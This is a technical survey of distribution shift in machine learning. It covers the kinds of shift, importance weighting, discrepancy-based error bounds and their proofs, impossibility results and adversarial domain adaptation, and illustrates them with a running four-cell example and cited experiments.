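# Distribution shift in deep networks: domain adaptation, distributionally robust optimisation and disagreement-based methods

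## What is distribution shift, and what can a learner know about it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data on which people later use it. Most learning algorithms assume that the two distributions are the same, and a model usually loses accuracy when they differ. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work email and then used on the same person's private email. The private messages have different senders, subjects and attachments, so the filter will probably discard some that the person wanted.

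Four lines of research address distribution shift. One measures a distance between the training and test distributions and uses it to bound the error. Another trains a network so that its internal features look similar on both. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains against the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the training data, and the most recent line trains a second model to disagree with the first. These methods start from different information, and much of what each can guarantee depends on that information.

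### Source, target and expected loss

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its correct label. The labelled training data come from the source distribution, S. People use the model on data from the target distribution, T, from which a learner usually sees only unlabelled inputs, or nothing at all, in advance. S(x, y) is the probability of drawing input x together with label y from S, and S(x) is the probability of drawing x whatever its label.

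A model h is a function from inputs to labels. The learner picks it from a hypothesis class H, for instance all the functions that a given network can compute as its weights vary. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) sets a price on answering h(x) when the truth is y; the simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss on the target is the average price over T:

R(h; T) = Σ T(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y), summed over all pairs of x and y.

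(For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) With the 0-1 loss, this is the error rate. It is the quantity that matters in use, but a learner cannot compute it without target labels.

The learner can compute the average loss on its n labelled source examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the h in H that minimises this average. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains the justification, which is that for any fixed h, the expected value of the average over a random source sample is R(h; S). This is also R(h; T) if T equals S. If T differs from S, the calculation still uses only data from S, and more source data only makes the estimate of R(h; S) more precise. A test set held back from the source data, the usual safeguard, also estimates only R(h; S).

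### How far accuracy falls

Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, measured an extreme case. The source dataset, PlantVillage, contains photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds under even light. The target dataset, PlantDoc, contains field and internet photographs with clutter, shadow and overlapping leaves. They kept the 21 crop-and-disease categories that the datasets share and fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 70% of the PlantVillage images. The network correctly classified 99.73% of held-out PlantVillage images but only 32.05% of 2,081 PlantDoc leaves, on which its average confidence was still 79.76%.

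The second figure is above the roughly 5% that blind guessing among 21 categories would give, so something carried over, and Xiang and colleagues are too harsh in calling it near-random. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had already cropped each leaf out of its photograph. The drop was measured on a single pair of collections, which may differ in how often each disease appears and how people labelled the images, as well as in how the images look.

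Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of automated analysis of wildlife photographs from unattended cameras. Only 62% of the studies had tested for a drop in performance outside the training data. Where researchers had measured the drop, it ranged from about six points to nearly seventy, on metrics that differ from study to study. One cause is that a fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times, so a network can use the background as a clue to the species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with Canadian park cameras in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

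A poor score on T does not by itself prove shift. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five networks on each of three collections of eye photographs. The AUC (the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance) averaged 0.913 on held-out images from the same collection and 0.702 on the other two. On a fourth collection it was about 0.5. But networks they trained on that fourth collection did hardly better there, so at least part of the problem was in its images or labels rather than in the change of collection.

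Shift can arise even when people try hard to prevent it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image recognition, using the same photo-sharing site and labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across models, with the best dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. They split the gap into three parts: sampling error, a decade of tuning to the old test set, and a real difference between the old and new distributions. With 10,000 new images, sampling error accounts for about one point either way. If tuning were to blame, later models should have shown diminishing returns on the new test set, but each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This left a difference in distribution as the remaining explanation. A later work, *The Impact of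 the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), attributes part of the drop to images with several valid labels, of which the benchmark accepts only one.

Source accuracy seems to be some guide to which model to pick, since the order of the models hardly changed between the two ImageNet test sets, but it isn't a dependable one. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pretrained networks on white blood cells photographed with different scanners. The best network on the source came tenth on the target that differed most. All 15 had source scores between 0.98 and 0.997, so there was little difference between them to carry over to the target, whereas the ImageNet models had ranged from 21% to 83%.

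### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

S(x, y) = S(x) · S(y | x) = S(y) · S(x | y).

Here S(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x, and S(x | y) is the probability of input x given label y. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same: S(x) ≠ T(x) and S(y | x) = T(y | x). The spam filter is an example if the owner would give any message the same label in both mailboxes. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue images, isolates this case by pairing hospitals that define the label the same way.

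Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change but the inputs within each class stay the same: S(y) ≠ T(y), but S(x | y) = T(x | y). Influenza is more common in January than in July, but a patient with influenza has the same symptoms in either month. A cough is therefore better evidence of influenza in January, so T(y | x) also differs from S(y | x), which conflicts with the covariate shift assumption. Kimura and Hino, who call label shift "target shift", describe a way to correct for it using unlabelled target data. Let C be the table whose entry (i, j) is the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the model puts in class i. Let b be the list of shares of target inputs that the model puts in each class, and let w be the list of unknown ratios T(j)/S(j). If inputs within each class have not changed, the model confuses the classes at the same rates as before, so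 b = Cw. Solving for w and multiplying each ratio by S(j) gives the new class frequencies.

The method depends on its assumption holding. Sharma and Tapadiva tried it on blood cells where the class frequencies had shifted and a change of scanner had also made cells within a class look different. The method lowered the score in all 18 combinations of target and class frequencies they tested.

Subpopulation shift means that the same groups are present in both distributions but in different proportions. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 98% of words right for one accent and 60% for another. If the first accent makes up 90% of the source, overall accuracy there is 94.2%. If the proportions are reversed in the target, overall accuracy is 63.8%, even though accuracy on each accent is unchanged. This is why researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the predefined group where the model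 performs worst. Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the classes. *ALSA* (2025), a paper on estimating accuracy without labels, uses the bird photographs of Waterbirds and a set of Amazon data as its test cases for subpopulation shift.

Finally, the labelling rule may change, so that S(y | x) ≠ T(y | x) for the same x. Two teachers can rank a pile of essays in the same order and still draw the line between a B and a C in different places. *CalibCause* (2026) reports that graders of diabetic eye disease at different sites also place the boundaries between grades differently. A model built without one site's data reached an agreement score of 0.524 there (1 is perfect), compared with 0.746 for a model that had also trained on that site. Adjusting the first model's four cut-off points to fit 200 labelled local images recovered 0.07 to 0.09. The same adjustment on familiar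 data gained only 0.011, so most of the recovery seems to come from correcting for the different boundaries.

No amount of unlabelled data could have replaced the labels on those 200 images. Suppose two clinics receive identical streams of photographs, but their graders apply different rules and give opposite answers on a fraction d of them. A learner with labelled source data and unlabelled photographs from one of the clinics gets the same data whichever clinic it is, so it returns the same model h. The model is wrong on each disputed photograph at one clinic or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least d, so its error is at least d/2 at one of the clinics, or 50% if the graders disagree on every photograph.

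So every method that doesn't use target labels has to assume something about T(y | x). Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, let the source and target labelling rules differ but note that the difference must be small for adaptation to be possible. Covariate shift is the stronger assumption that the rules are the same. Even that may not be enough, since Redko and colleagues list several impossibility results that hold under covariate shift for learners with unlabelled target data.

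### Importance weighting

If covariate shift does hold, there is a classical remedy, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000. Start from the expected loss on the target, with the joint distribution factored:

R(h; T) = Σ T(x) · T(y | x) · ℓ(h(x), y).

The labelling rule is the same on both sides, so S(y | x) can replace T(y | x). Then multiply and divide by S(x):

R(h; T) = Σ S(x) · S(y | x) · [T(x)/S(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y).

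The right-hand side is the source average of the loss multiplied by a weight, w(x) = T(x)/S(x). A learner can estimate it from labelled source examples by multiplying each example's loss by w(x), and can train on this weighted average instead of the plain one. The learner needs no target labels, because the weights depend on T only through its inputs. Kimura and Hino survey ways to estimate the weights from unlabelled samples, for instance by choosing them so that the weighted averages of the source inputs match the averages of the target inputs.

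Because the weight divides by S(x), it is undefined where S(x) is zero and T(x) is not. The source has no examples there either, so the weighted average omits that part of T and underestimates R(h; T) by whatever loss the model incurs there. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states the condition that rules this out: every region with positive probability under T must have positive probability under S.

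The weighted estimate becomes unreliable well before S(x) reaches zero. A region that is rare in S and common in T gets a large weight, so a few examples dominate the average and the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory avoids this problem by assuming that the ratio has an upper limit or that the learner knows it exactly. Neither assumption is very plausible for photographs. Xiang and colleagues found a gap in average colour saturation of 3.9 standard deviations between PlantVillage and PlantDoc (comparing class averages), so a typical field photograph probably has almost no counterpart in the source.

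### Four cells on a line

To illustrate these quantities, suppose inputs fall into four cells on a line, A, B, C and D, in that order. The true label is 0 on A and B and 1 on C and D, under both distributions. The hypothesis class H consists of all single thresholds in either direction. Each model cuts the line at one place and gives one label to everything left of the cut and the other label to everything right of it. A cut beyond either end gives all four cells the same label.

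| Cell | S | T | True label | Correct model | Faulty model | Weight T/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The correct model cuts after B. The faulty model cuts after A, so it is wrong only on B, which makes up 10% of the source and 40% of the target. Importance weighting recovers the faulty model's target error from source data by multiplying B's source mass of 0.1 by its weight of 4, which gives 0.4.

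This is covariate shift. Half of each distribution has label 0, so comparing class frequencies would not reveal the shift. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to rule out label shift here, because label shift would preserve the ratio of A to B within class 0, which is four to one in the source and one to four in T. However, these inputs can't rule out a change in the labelling rule.

With unlimited source data, ERM would find the correct model, but with a small sample it can return the faulty one. A sample of 20 source examples has about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power 20) of including none from cell B, and then a cut after A fits the sample exactly as well as a cut after B. Weighting does not help choose between the two cuts, because there is no example from B to weight. It also does not separate two models that both fit every training example perfectly, as large networks often can, because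 a loss of zero stays zero under any weights.

Weighting also makes the estimates less precise. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight, which is 3.25 here, so 1,000 source examples give about as much precision as 308 unweighted ones. Kimura and Hino describe a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With the square root, the weights become 0.5 and 2, the estimates vary less, and the faulty model's estimated target error is 20%, half the true value.

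If we remove B and C from the source and give A and D a mass of 0.5 each, both remaining weights are 0.2. The faulty model makes no error on A or D, so its weighted error is zero, but its error on T is still 40%. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.2 over the source instead of 1, because the other 80% of the target lies where the source has no mass. Only the hypothesis class now constrains the labels of B and C. Thresholds that are right on A and D can cut after A, B or C. This excludes one of the four possible labellings of B and C (1 on B and 0 on C), and the data can't determine which of the other three is correct.

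### What each approach has to work with

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the setting of Mansour and colleagues, the learner has a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample. In the example, it can use these to estimate both columns of masses. It can then compute weights where they exist, measure how far apart the distributions are (using the discrepancy distance, for example), or train features that look the same on both.

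A DRO learner has labelled source data but none of the target information in the T column. Someone must decide beforehand how much the target might differ from S by choosing an uncertainty set, the set of distributions that training should protect against. Some versions also use group labels on the source examples. If the four cells were the groups, measuring the error in each group would reveal the faulty model, because it gets every example in B wrong and makes no errors on A, C and D.

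Disagreement-based error bounds apply once a model already exists. In the set-up described by Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, the given model stays fixed while a second model, the critic, is trained to agree with it on the source and disagree with it on the target. This requires source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, plus source labels if the bound is to include the model's measured error on S. The aim is to find out how large the model's error on T could be without using target labels. For the cut after A, the true error is 40%.

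## How can a distance between distributions bound the error on the target?

A learner can measure a model's error on the source. If it also had a limit on how much that error can change between S and T, adding the two would give an upper bound on the target error without target labels. Several groups have looked for a distance between distributions that provides this limit.

Let R(g, h; T) be the average of ℓ(g(x), h(x)) over target inputs. With the 0-1 loss, this is the share of target inputs that the functions g and h label differently. Let f_S and f_T be the functions that give the correct labels on the source and the target. Then R(h; T) = R(h, f_T; T).

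### The l1 distance

The l1 distance adds up the gap between the two distributions over all inputs, Σ |S(x) − T(x)|, and lies between 0 and 2. Suppose that the loss never exceeds M and that the same function f gives the correct labels on both sides. Then

R(h; T) − R(h; S) = Σ [T(x) − S(x)] · ℓ(h(x), f(x)).

Each loss is at most M, so the error changes by at most M times the l1 distance. Mohri gives this short proof in the lecture slides *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, then asks whether the bound is informative, which it usually isn't. In the four-cell example, the gap is 0.3 in every cell, so the l1 distance is 1.2 and the bound allows the error to rise by 120 percentage points. A more careful argument halves this to 60 points, because the cells where T is larger account for only half of the distance.

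However, the l1 distance includes differences that could never affect a model in H. Suppose we cut the line into 200 narrow cells instead of four, and S puts four times as much probability as T on each odd cell, while T puts four times as much as S on each even cell. The l1 distance is still 1.2. But if the true rule is a threshold, a threshold model is wrong either on a single stretch of the line or on everything outside that stretch. The odd and even cells in any stretch almost cancel, so the model's error differs between S and T by at most 0.6 percentage points.

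The l1 distance also cannot practically be estimated from samples of photographs. Two samples almost never share a photograph, even if they come from the same distribution, so the estimated distance is almost always 2, the maximum.

### Regions of disagreement

With the 0-1 loss, a model's error on T is the target mass of the region a where the model differs from the correct labels. Its error therefore changes by T(a) − S(a) from S to T, and the only regions that matter are those where some model in H could be wrong. The learner doesn't know the labelling function, but if that function belongs to H, then each of these regions is in HΔH, the collection of all regions where two members of H disagree. If H consists of single thresholds in either direction, HΔH consists of the intervals and their complements.

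Given any collection of regions A, the d_A distance is the largest value of |S(a) − T(a)| over the regions a in A. Statisticians already had this distance when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, brought it to domain adaptation. Mansour and colleagues then extended the idea beyond counts of errors. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max |R(g, h; S) − R(g, h; T)|, over all pairs g and h in H.

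With the 0-1 loss this equals the d_A distance on HΔH, but the definition also works for regression. The discrepancy is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, though it can be zero for two different distributions. For example, with the squared loss and the functions h(x) = wx on a line, the expected loss between two functions depends on the distribution only through the average of x². This average is 1 both for a source with every input at 1 and for a target with half its inputs at 1 and half at −1, so their discrepancy is zero.

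In the four-cell example, T exceeds S by 0.3 on each of B and C and falls short by 0.3 on each of A and D. The largest difference over any interval is 0.6, on B and C together. It comes from the thresholds after A and after C, which disagree on 20% of the source and 80% of the target. The discrepancy is no better than half the l1 distance here because the cells where T is larger are adjacent. On the line with 200 alternating cells, the discrepancy is only 0.006.

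### A bound and its proof

Let h*_S be the member of H with the lowest expected loss on S, and h*_T the member with the lowest expected loss on T. Assume that the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, ℓ(a, c) ≤ ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c). The 0-1 loss and the absolute difference both do. The squared loss does not, since going from 0 to 2 costs 4 in one step but only 2 in two steps of 1. Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues states that for every h in H,

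R(h; T) ≤ R(h*_T; T) + R(h, h*_S; S) + disc(S, T) + R(h*_S, h*_T; T).

The proof takes three steps.

1. Go from h to the correct labels f_T by way of h*_S and h*_T. Applying the triangle inequality twice at each input and averaging over T gives R(h, f_T; T) ≤ R(h, h*_S; T) + R(h*_S, h*_T; T) + R(h*_T, f_T; T).
2. Both h and h*_S belong to H, so their expected loss against each other changes by at most the discrepancy between S and T. Hence R(h, h*_S; T) ≤ R(h, h*_S; S) + disc(S, T).
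3. Put the second inequality into the first. The term R(h*_T, f_T; T) is just R(h*_T; T), which gives the theorem.

In the paper, the theorem is stated with the last term over S, but the proof gives it over T, as above. The version over S is also true, but proving it requires first applying the discrepancy to h and h*_T, and then using the triangle inequality on the source to go from h to h*_T through h*_S.

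R(h*_T; T) is the lowest target error that any model in H can reach. R(h, h*_S; S) is small if training on the source went well. The last term, R(h*_S, h*_T; T), measures how much the best source model and the best target model differ on target inputs.

In the four-cell example, the correct model is the best one on both distributions and makes no errors, so R(h*_T; T) and R(h*_S, h*_T; T) are both zero. Its bound is therefore the discrepancy alone, 0.6. The faulty model differs from the correct one on 10% of the source, so its bound is 0.7. Their true target errors are 0 and 0.4. Both bounds hold, but they exceed 0.5, the expected error of random guessing on a two-class problem. They differ by only 0.1, while the true errors differ by 0.4.

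### An older bound

Mansour and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors:

R(h; T) ≤ R(h; S) + disc(S, T) + λ, where λ is the smallest value of R(g; S) + R(g; T) over all g in H.

Here λ is the combined error of the model that does best on the two distributions together. If the correct labelling function belongs to H, λ is zero and the two bounds are the same. They differ if no model in H is very good. Suppose H contains a single model, with an error of 35% on both S and T. The discrepancy is zero because there is no other model to disagree with. Theorem 8 gives a bound of 35%, which equals the true error, while the older bound counts the error three times and gives 105%. This case is extreme, but Mansour and colleagues point out that a factor of three can also arise in more realistic ones, especially if the labelling function is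 far from anything in H.

The older bound can also be smaller than Theorem 8's, so neither bound is always the smaller one. Suppose the source label of cell B in the four-cell example were 1, while the target labels stayed the same. The best source model now cuts after A, and the best target model cuts after B. For the model that cuts after B, Theorem 8 gives 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.1, while the older bound gives 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. The model's true target error is zero.

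### Estimating the discrepancy from samples

In practice, the learner has a source sample Ŝ of m inputs and a target sample T̂ of n inputs. It can compute the discrepancy between the samples, but a flexible H will find differences between them that are only noise. Mansour and colleagues correct for this with the Rademacher complexity of H. To compute it, give each input in a sample a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the member of H whose outputs correlate best with the signs. The complexity is twice the average correlation over many random draws. For models that output 0 or 1, it is close to 0 if H can't follow noise and about 1 if H can fit any labelling of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, for the 0-1 loss,

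disc(S, T) ≤ disc(Ŝ, T̂) + 4·[Rad(Ŝ) + Rad(T̂)] + 3·√(log(4/δ)/2m) + 3·√(log(4/δ)/2n).

With 10,000 inputs in each sample and 95% confidence, the two square roots contribute about 0.09. Even for thresholds on a line, the complexity terms add roughly 0.2. Mansour and colleagues note that the factor of 4 can be reduced to 2. These corrections shrink towards zero as the samples grow, provided that H has limited capacity. This convergence is the main advantage over the l1 distance, and it requires no labels.

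### A guarantee at every input

Theorem 8 compares a model with the best members of its class. Mansour and colleagues also compare two runs of the same algorithm. Let h be the model that the algorithm returns from the labelled source sample, and h′ the model it would have returned from the target sample if that had come with labels. Their Theorem 11 covers kernel methods, such as support vector machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples through a similarity function K. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty α‖h‖² on complicated functions. Suppose that K(x, x) is at most κ², that the loss changes by at most c times any change in the prediction, that f_T belongs to H, and that f_T also gives the correct labels on the source sample. Then for every input x and label y,

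|ℓ(h′(x), y) − ℓ(h(x), y)| ≤ κc · √(disc(Ŝ, T̂)/α).

This is because the two runs minimise almost the same quantity. For any given model, the average loss on the two samples differs by at most the discrepancy, because f_T is in H. The penalty makes each objective rise quadratically away from its minimum, so the two minimisers are close, with ‖h′ − h‖² at most disc(Ŝ, T̂)/α. The predictions then differ by at most κ‖h′ − h‖ at any input, and the losses by at most c times that.

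This bound holds at every input, not only on average, but it is useful only with a strong penalty. If κ and c are 1 and the discrepancy is 0.01, the limit on the difference in loss is 0.32 for α = 0.1 but 3.2 for α = 0.001. A strong penalty can also make h′ itself a poor model, and then being close to it is of little use. If the source and target labels differ, the version for the squared loss has a further term that remains even when the discrepancy is zero.

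### Reweighting the source to reduce the discrepancy

The guarantee also suggests an algorithm, discrepancy minimisation, which gives the source examples weights q that add up to 1. It chooses the weights that make disc(q, T̂) as small as possible and then trains on the weighted sample. Importance weighting is meant to match the target's frequency at every input, whereas discrepancy minimisation only has to match it on regions where two members of H disagree. Discrepancy minimisation can therefore work even if the source and target samples have no inputs in common.

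For the 0-1 loss, finding the weights means solving a linear program with constraints for each way a pair of models can split the sample. The number of constraints grows quickly with the capacity of H. For the squared loss and linear functions, only the averages of products of input coordinates matter, and a semidefinite program (a standard type of convex optimisation) finds the weights in polynomial time.

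A much simpler rule works for thresholds on a line. Each source point gets a weight equal to the share of target points that lie between it and the next source point. The rule assumes that no target point comes before the first source point. For example, if the source points are at 1, 4 and 6, and five of ten target points lie between 1 and 4, two between 4 and 6, and three beyond 6, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

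The discrepancy after this weighting is 0.5, and no other weights can do better. Two thresholds, one just after 1 and one just before 4, disagree on half of the target sample but on none of the source points, so their disagreement on the source is zero under any weights. In general, the discrepancy can't fall below the largest target mass of any region in HΔH that contains no source points. Mansour and colleagues prove that their rule always attains this lower bound on a line.

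All four cells of the running example have some source mass, so weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 reproduce T and reduce the discrepancy from 0.6 to 0. The bound becomes 0 for the correct model and 0.4 for the faulty one, which are their true errors. If we remove B and C from the source, no choice of weights can reduce the discrepancy below 0.8.

### The first experiments

Mansour and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and described the results as preliminary. In one experiment, the source and target were bell curves centred at −1 and +1 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 2. The correct label was 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, and H consisted of single thresholds, none of which can label every point correctly. Ordinary training put the cut at −1 and labelled everything to its right as 1. This is wrong on about 16% of the source, which is the best a threshold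 can do there, but on 50% of the target. After reweighting, the learner put the cut at +1 and labelled everything to its left as 1, which is wrong on only about 16% of the target.

Before reweighting, the discrepancy in this experiment is 0.38, and the best source and target models disagree on 66% of the target. Theorem 8 gives a bound of 0.16 + 0 + 0.38 + 0.66 = 1.20 for the source-trained model, and the older bound is also 1.20. Both exceed 1, so they are vacuous, even though Mansour and colleagues designed the experiment to illustrate the theory. The theory still led to a method that worked.

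The other experiment used ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, in 16 dimensions. The best linear function had opposite slopes on the source and the target. Reweighting gave a target error between those from training on the source and training on labelled target data. Solving the semidefinite program for several thousand points took about 15 seconds on a single processor.

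In both experiments, H was too simple to fit the labels everywhere, so the results depended heavily on which inputs had the most weight. Any reweighting is most likely to help in this situation. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about large networks that fit their training data perfectly.

### Terms that need target labels

The discrepancy is the only part of these bounds that a learner can estimate from unlabelled target data. R(h*_T; T), R(h*_S, h*_T; T) and λ all depend on target labels. In the bell-curve example, the disagreement between the best models was the largest term in Theorem 8, and a learner without target labels could not have known this. The problem is common in the field. Redko and colleagues list 24 sets of learning bounds in their survey and mark 16 as containing a term that the learner can't estimate.

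Deep networks add another difficulty, because the discrepancy is set by the worst pair of models in H and so can only grow as H grows. Suppose H contains a constant model and a domain classifier that correctly identifies 99% of inputs from each domain. These two models disagree on 99% of the target and 1% of the source, so the discrepancy is at least 0.98, whatever the task. A network should have little trouble distinguishing PlantVillage's plain backgrounds from PlantDoc's cluttered ones, so the bound is almost certainly vacuous for data like these.

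More data doesn't help if the networks in H can fit any labelling of the two samples. Two of them can then agree on every source example and disagree on every target example, which makes the measured discrepancy 1. The Rademacher terms add another 8 to the bound. The bound would be the same for a network that performs perfectly on the target and for one that fails completely. One alternative is to bound the error of one fixed model, which replaces the search over all pairs with a search for a single critic. The margin disparity discrepancy similarly fixes one member of the pair during training.

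### When adaptation is impossible

Better mathematics can't eliminate the need for assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied three: that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, that some model in H has low error on both source and target, and that covariate shift holds. They proved that no algorithm that sees no target labels is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

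The four cells show what goes wrong if the input distributions are too different. Suppose the source contains no examples from B or C, and the true rule is a cut either after A or after C. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and in both cases some threshold makes no errors on either distribution. The learner's data are the same under both rules, which disagree only on B and C, and these cells make up 80% of the target. Any model therefore has a target error of at least 40% under one of the rules, as with the two clinics whose graders followed different rules. If both rules are equally likely, its average error is also at least 40%, so the difficulty isn't confined to the worst case.

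The line with 200 cells shows why H must contain a model that does well on both the source and the target. Suppose the source is uniform over the odd cells and the target is uniform over the even cells. For thresholds, the discrepancy is only 0.01. All the source labels are 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Each input has one correct label, so covariate shift holds. The available data are again the same in both cases, and any model's target errors across the two add up to 100%.

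The older bound helps explain why covariate shift is such a weak assumption here. If the discrepancy and λ are both small, a model with low source error also has low target error, and the proof doesn't assume covariate shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues also found pairs of tasks with identical training data where reweighting the source greatly improves performance on one task and dramatically worsens it on the other.

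Two years later, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data the learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also showed that in some settings most of this data can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner then needs no more source labels than in ordinary learning.

Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, reply that the negative results concern problems in which no model in H does well even on the training data. They point out that the best source error in Ben-David and Urner's counterexample is one half. This is a fair reply to that counterexample, but it doesn't cover the line with 200 cells, where a constant model makes no source errors.

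### Comparing fewer pairs of models

Cortes and colleagues also address a weakness of discrepancy minimisation: it guards against the worst pair of models in H, even though the source labels already make many models in H implausible. Their local discrepancy allows one member of the pair to be any model in H but restricts the other to a smaller set H″ of plausible labelling functions, such as those with a low loss on the weighted source sample.

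In the four-cell example, only the correct model has zero source error. If H″ contains that model alone, the local discrepancy is 0.3 instead of 0.6. Adding it to the source error gives a bound of 0.3 for the correct model and 0.4 for the faulty one, which is the faulty model's exact target error. These bounds assume that the target labels follow a rule in H″. If H″ also admits models with a source error of 10%, it includes the cuts after A and after C, and the local discrepancy returns to 0.6.

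For each model h, their algorithm chooses weights on the source examples that bring the weighted source loss as close as possible to the losses h would have on the target under the labellings in H″. The weights may be negative and need not add up to 1. This reduces to scoring h by the midpoint between its largest and smallest loss on the target inputs over all the labellings in H″, plus the usual penalty. The source labels then matter mainly because they determine which functions belong in H″.

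In an artificial test, Cortes and colleagues drew source inputs evenly from 0.2 to 1 and target inputs from 0 to 0.25, with labels that followed −x + x³ plus noise. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of about −0.40 on the source and −0.96 on the target. The new algorithm came closer to the best line for the target than discrepancy minimisation did. They also tested it alongside several other methods on simulated robot arms, product reviews and four collections of images, where it was the only method that consistently matched or beat discrepancy minimisation.

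The algorithm used 10 labelled target examples in the robot task and 50 in the others to choose the size of H″, so these comparisons were not fully unsupervised. Cortes and colleagues gave the competing methods the same labels to keep the comparison fair. All the methods used kernel ridge regression, so the results do not show how the algorithm would work with deep networks.

### Adding some target labels

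With a moderate number of target labels, the learner can avoid pairs of models altogether. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, use a labelled discrepancy, which is the largest value of R(h; T) − R(h; S) over single models h in H. Let the learner give weights q, adding up to 1, to all its labelled examples from both distributions, and let s be the total weight on the source examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

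R(h; T) ≤ weighted average loss + s · (labelled discrepancy) + 2·Rad_q + ‖q‖ · √(log(1/δ)/2),

where Rad_q is a weighted form of the Rademacher complexity and ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The quantity 1/‖q‖² acts as the effective sample size, and it agrees with the rule of thumb for importance weighting. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any choice of weights, some model in H has a target loss that reaches the weighted average loss plus the discrepancy term, give or take the sampling terms. A bound of this kind therefore can't do without the discrepancy.

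The formula shows when source data are worth using. Suppose a learner has 100 labelled target examples and 10,000 labelled source examples, and ignore the complexity term. At 95% confidence, training on the target alone gives a sampling term of 0.12. Weighting all 10,100 examples equally reduces this to 0.01 but adds almost the whole labelled discrepancy to the bound. The source data therefore improve the bound only if the labelled discrepancy is below about 0.11.

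Awasthi and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that chooses the weights and the model together, and tested it on pretrained networks. Compared with fine-tuning the full network on target data alone, the method raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and from 65.8% to 68.3% on the Civil dataset. When they trained only the last layer, the gains were 1.0 and 2.7 points. The improvements are modest but fairly consistent, and they depend on target labels.

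Awasthi and colleagues also extend the theory to unlabelled targets, where the learner can't compute the labelled discrepancy. They replace it with an unlabelled discrepancy plus a measure of how well some single model h₀ in H fits the labels on both distributions. Without target labels, they can only assume that such a model exists, much as the older bound requires assuming that λ is small.

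## How does adversarial training make two domains look alike?

For a deep network, the discrepancy between two collections of photographs is usually close to 1. But the network's last layer works on features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from each input, and training can change these. If the features have nearly the same distribution on S and T, the discrepancy for the last layer is small, however different the photographs look. Adversarial training searches for such features. It trains a domain classifier to tell source from target by the features, and at the same time adjusts the features to increase the classifier's error.

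### From a classifier's error to a distance

Suppose a domain classifier answers 1 for "target" and 0 for "source". Let ε be its error rate, averaged over the two domains:

ε = ½ · [S(answer 1) + T(answer 0)].

Since T(answer 0) is 1 − T(answer 1), this rearranges to

T(answer 1) − S(answer 1) = 1 − 2ε.

The left-hand side is the difference in mass between T and S on the region of feature space where the classifier outputs 1. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over the regions where two label predictors disagree. So if the available domain classifiers can pick out each of these regions and its complement, the discrepancy is at most 1 − 2ε*, where ε* is the lowest error any of them can reach. If none of them can do better than 50% error, the discrepancy is zero.

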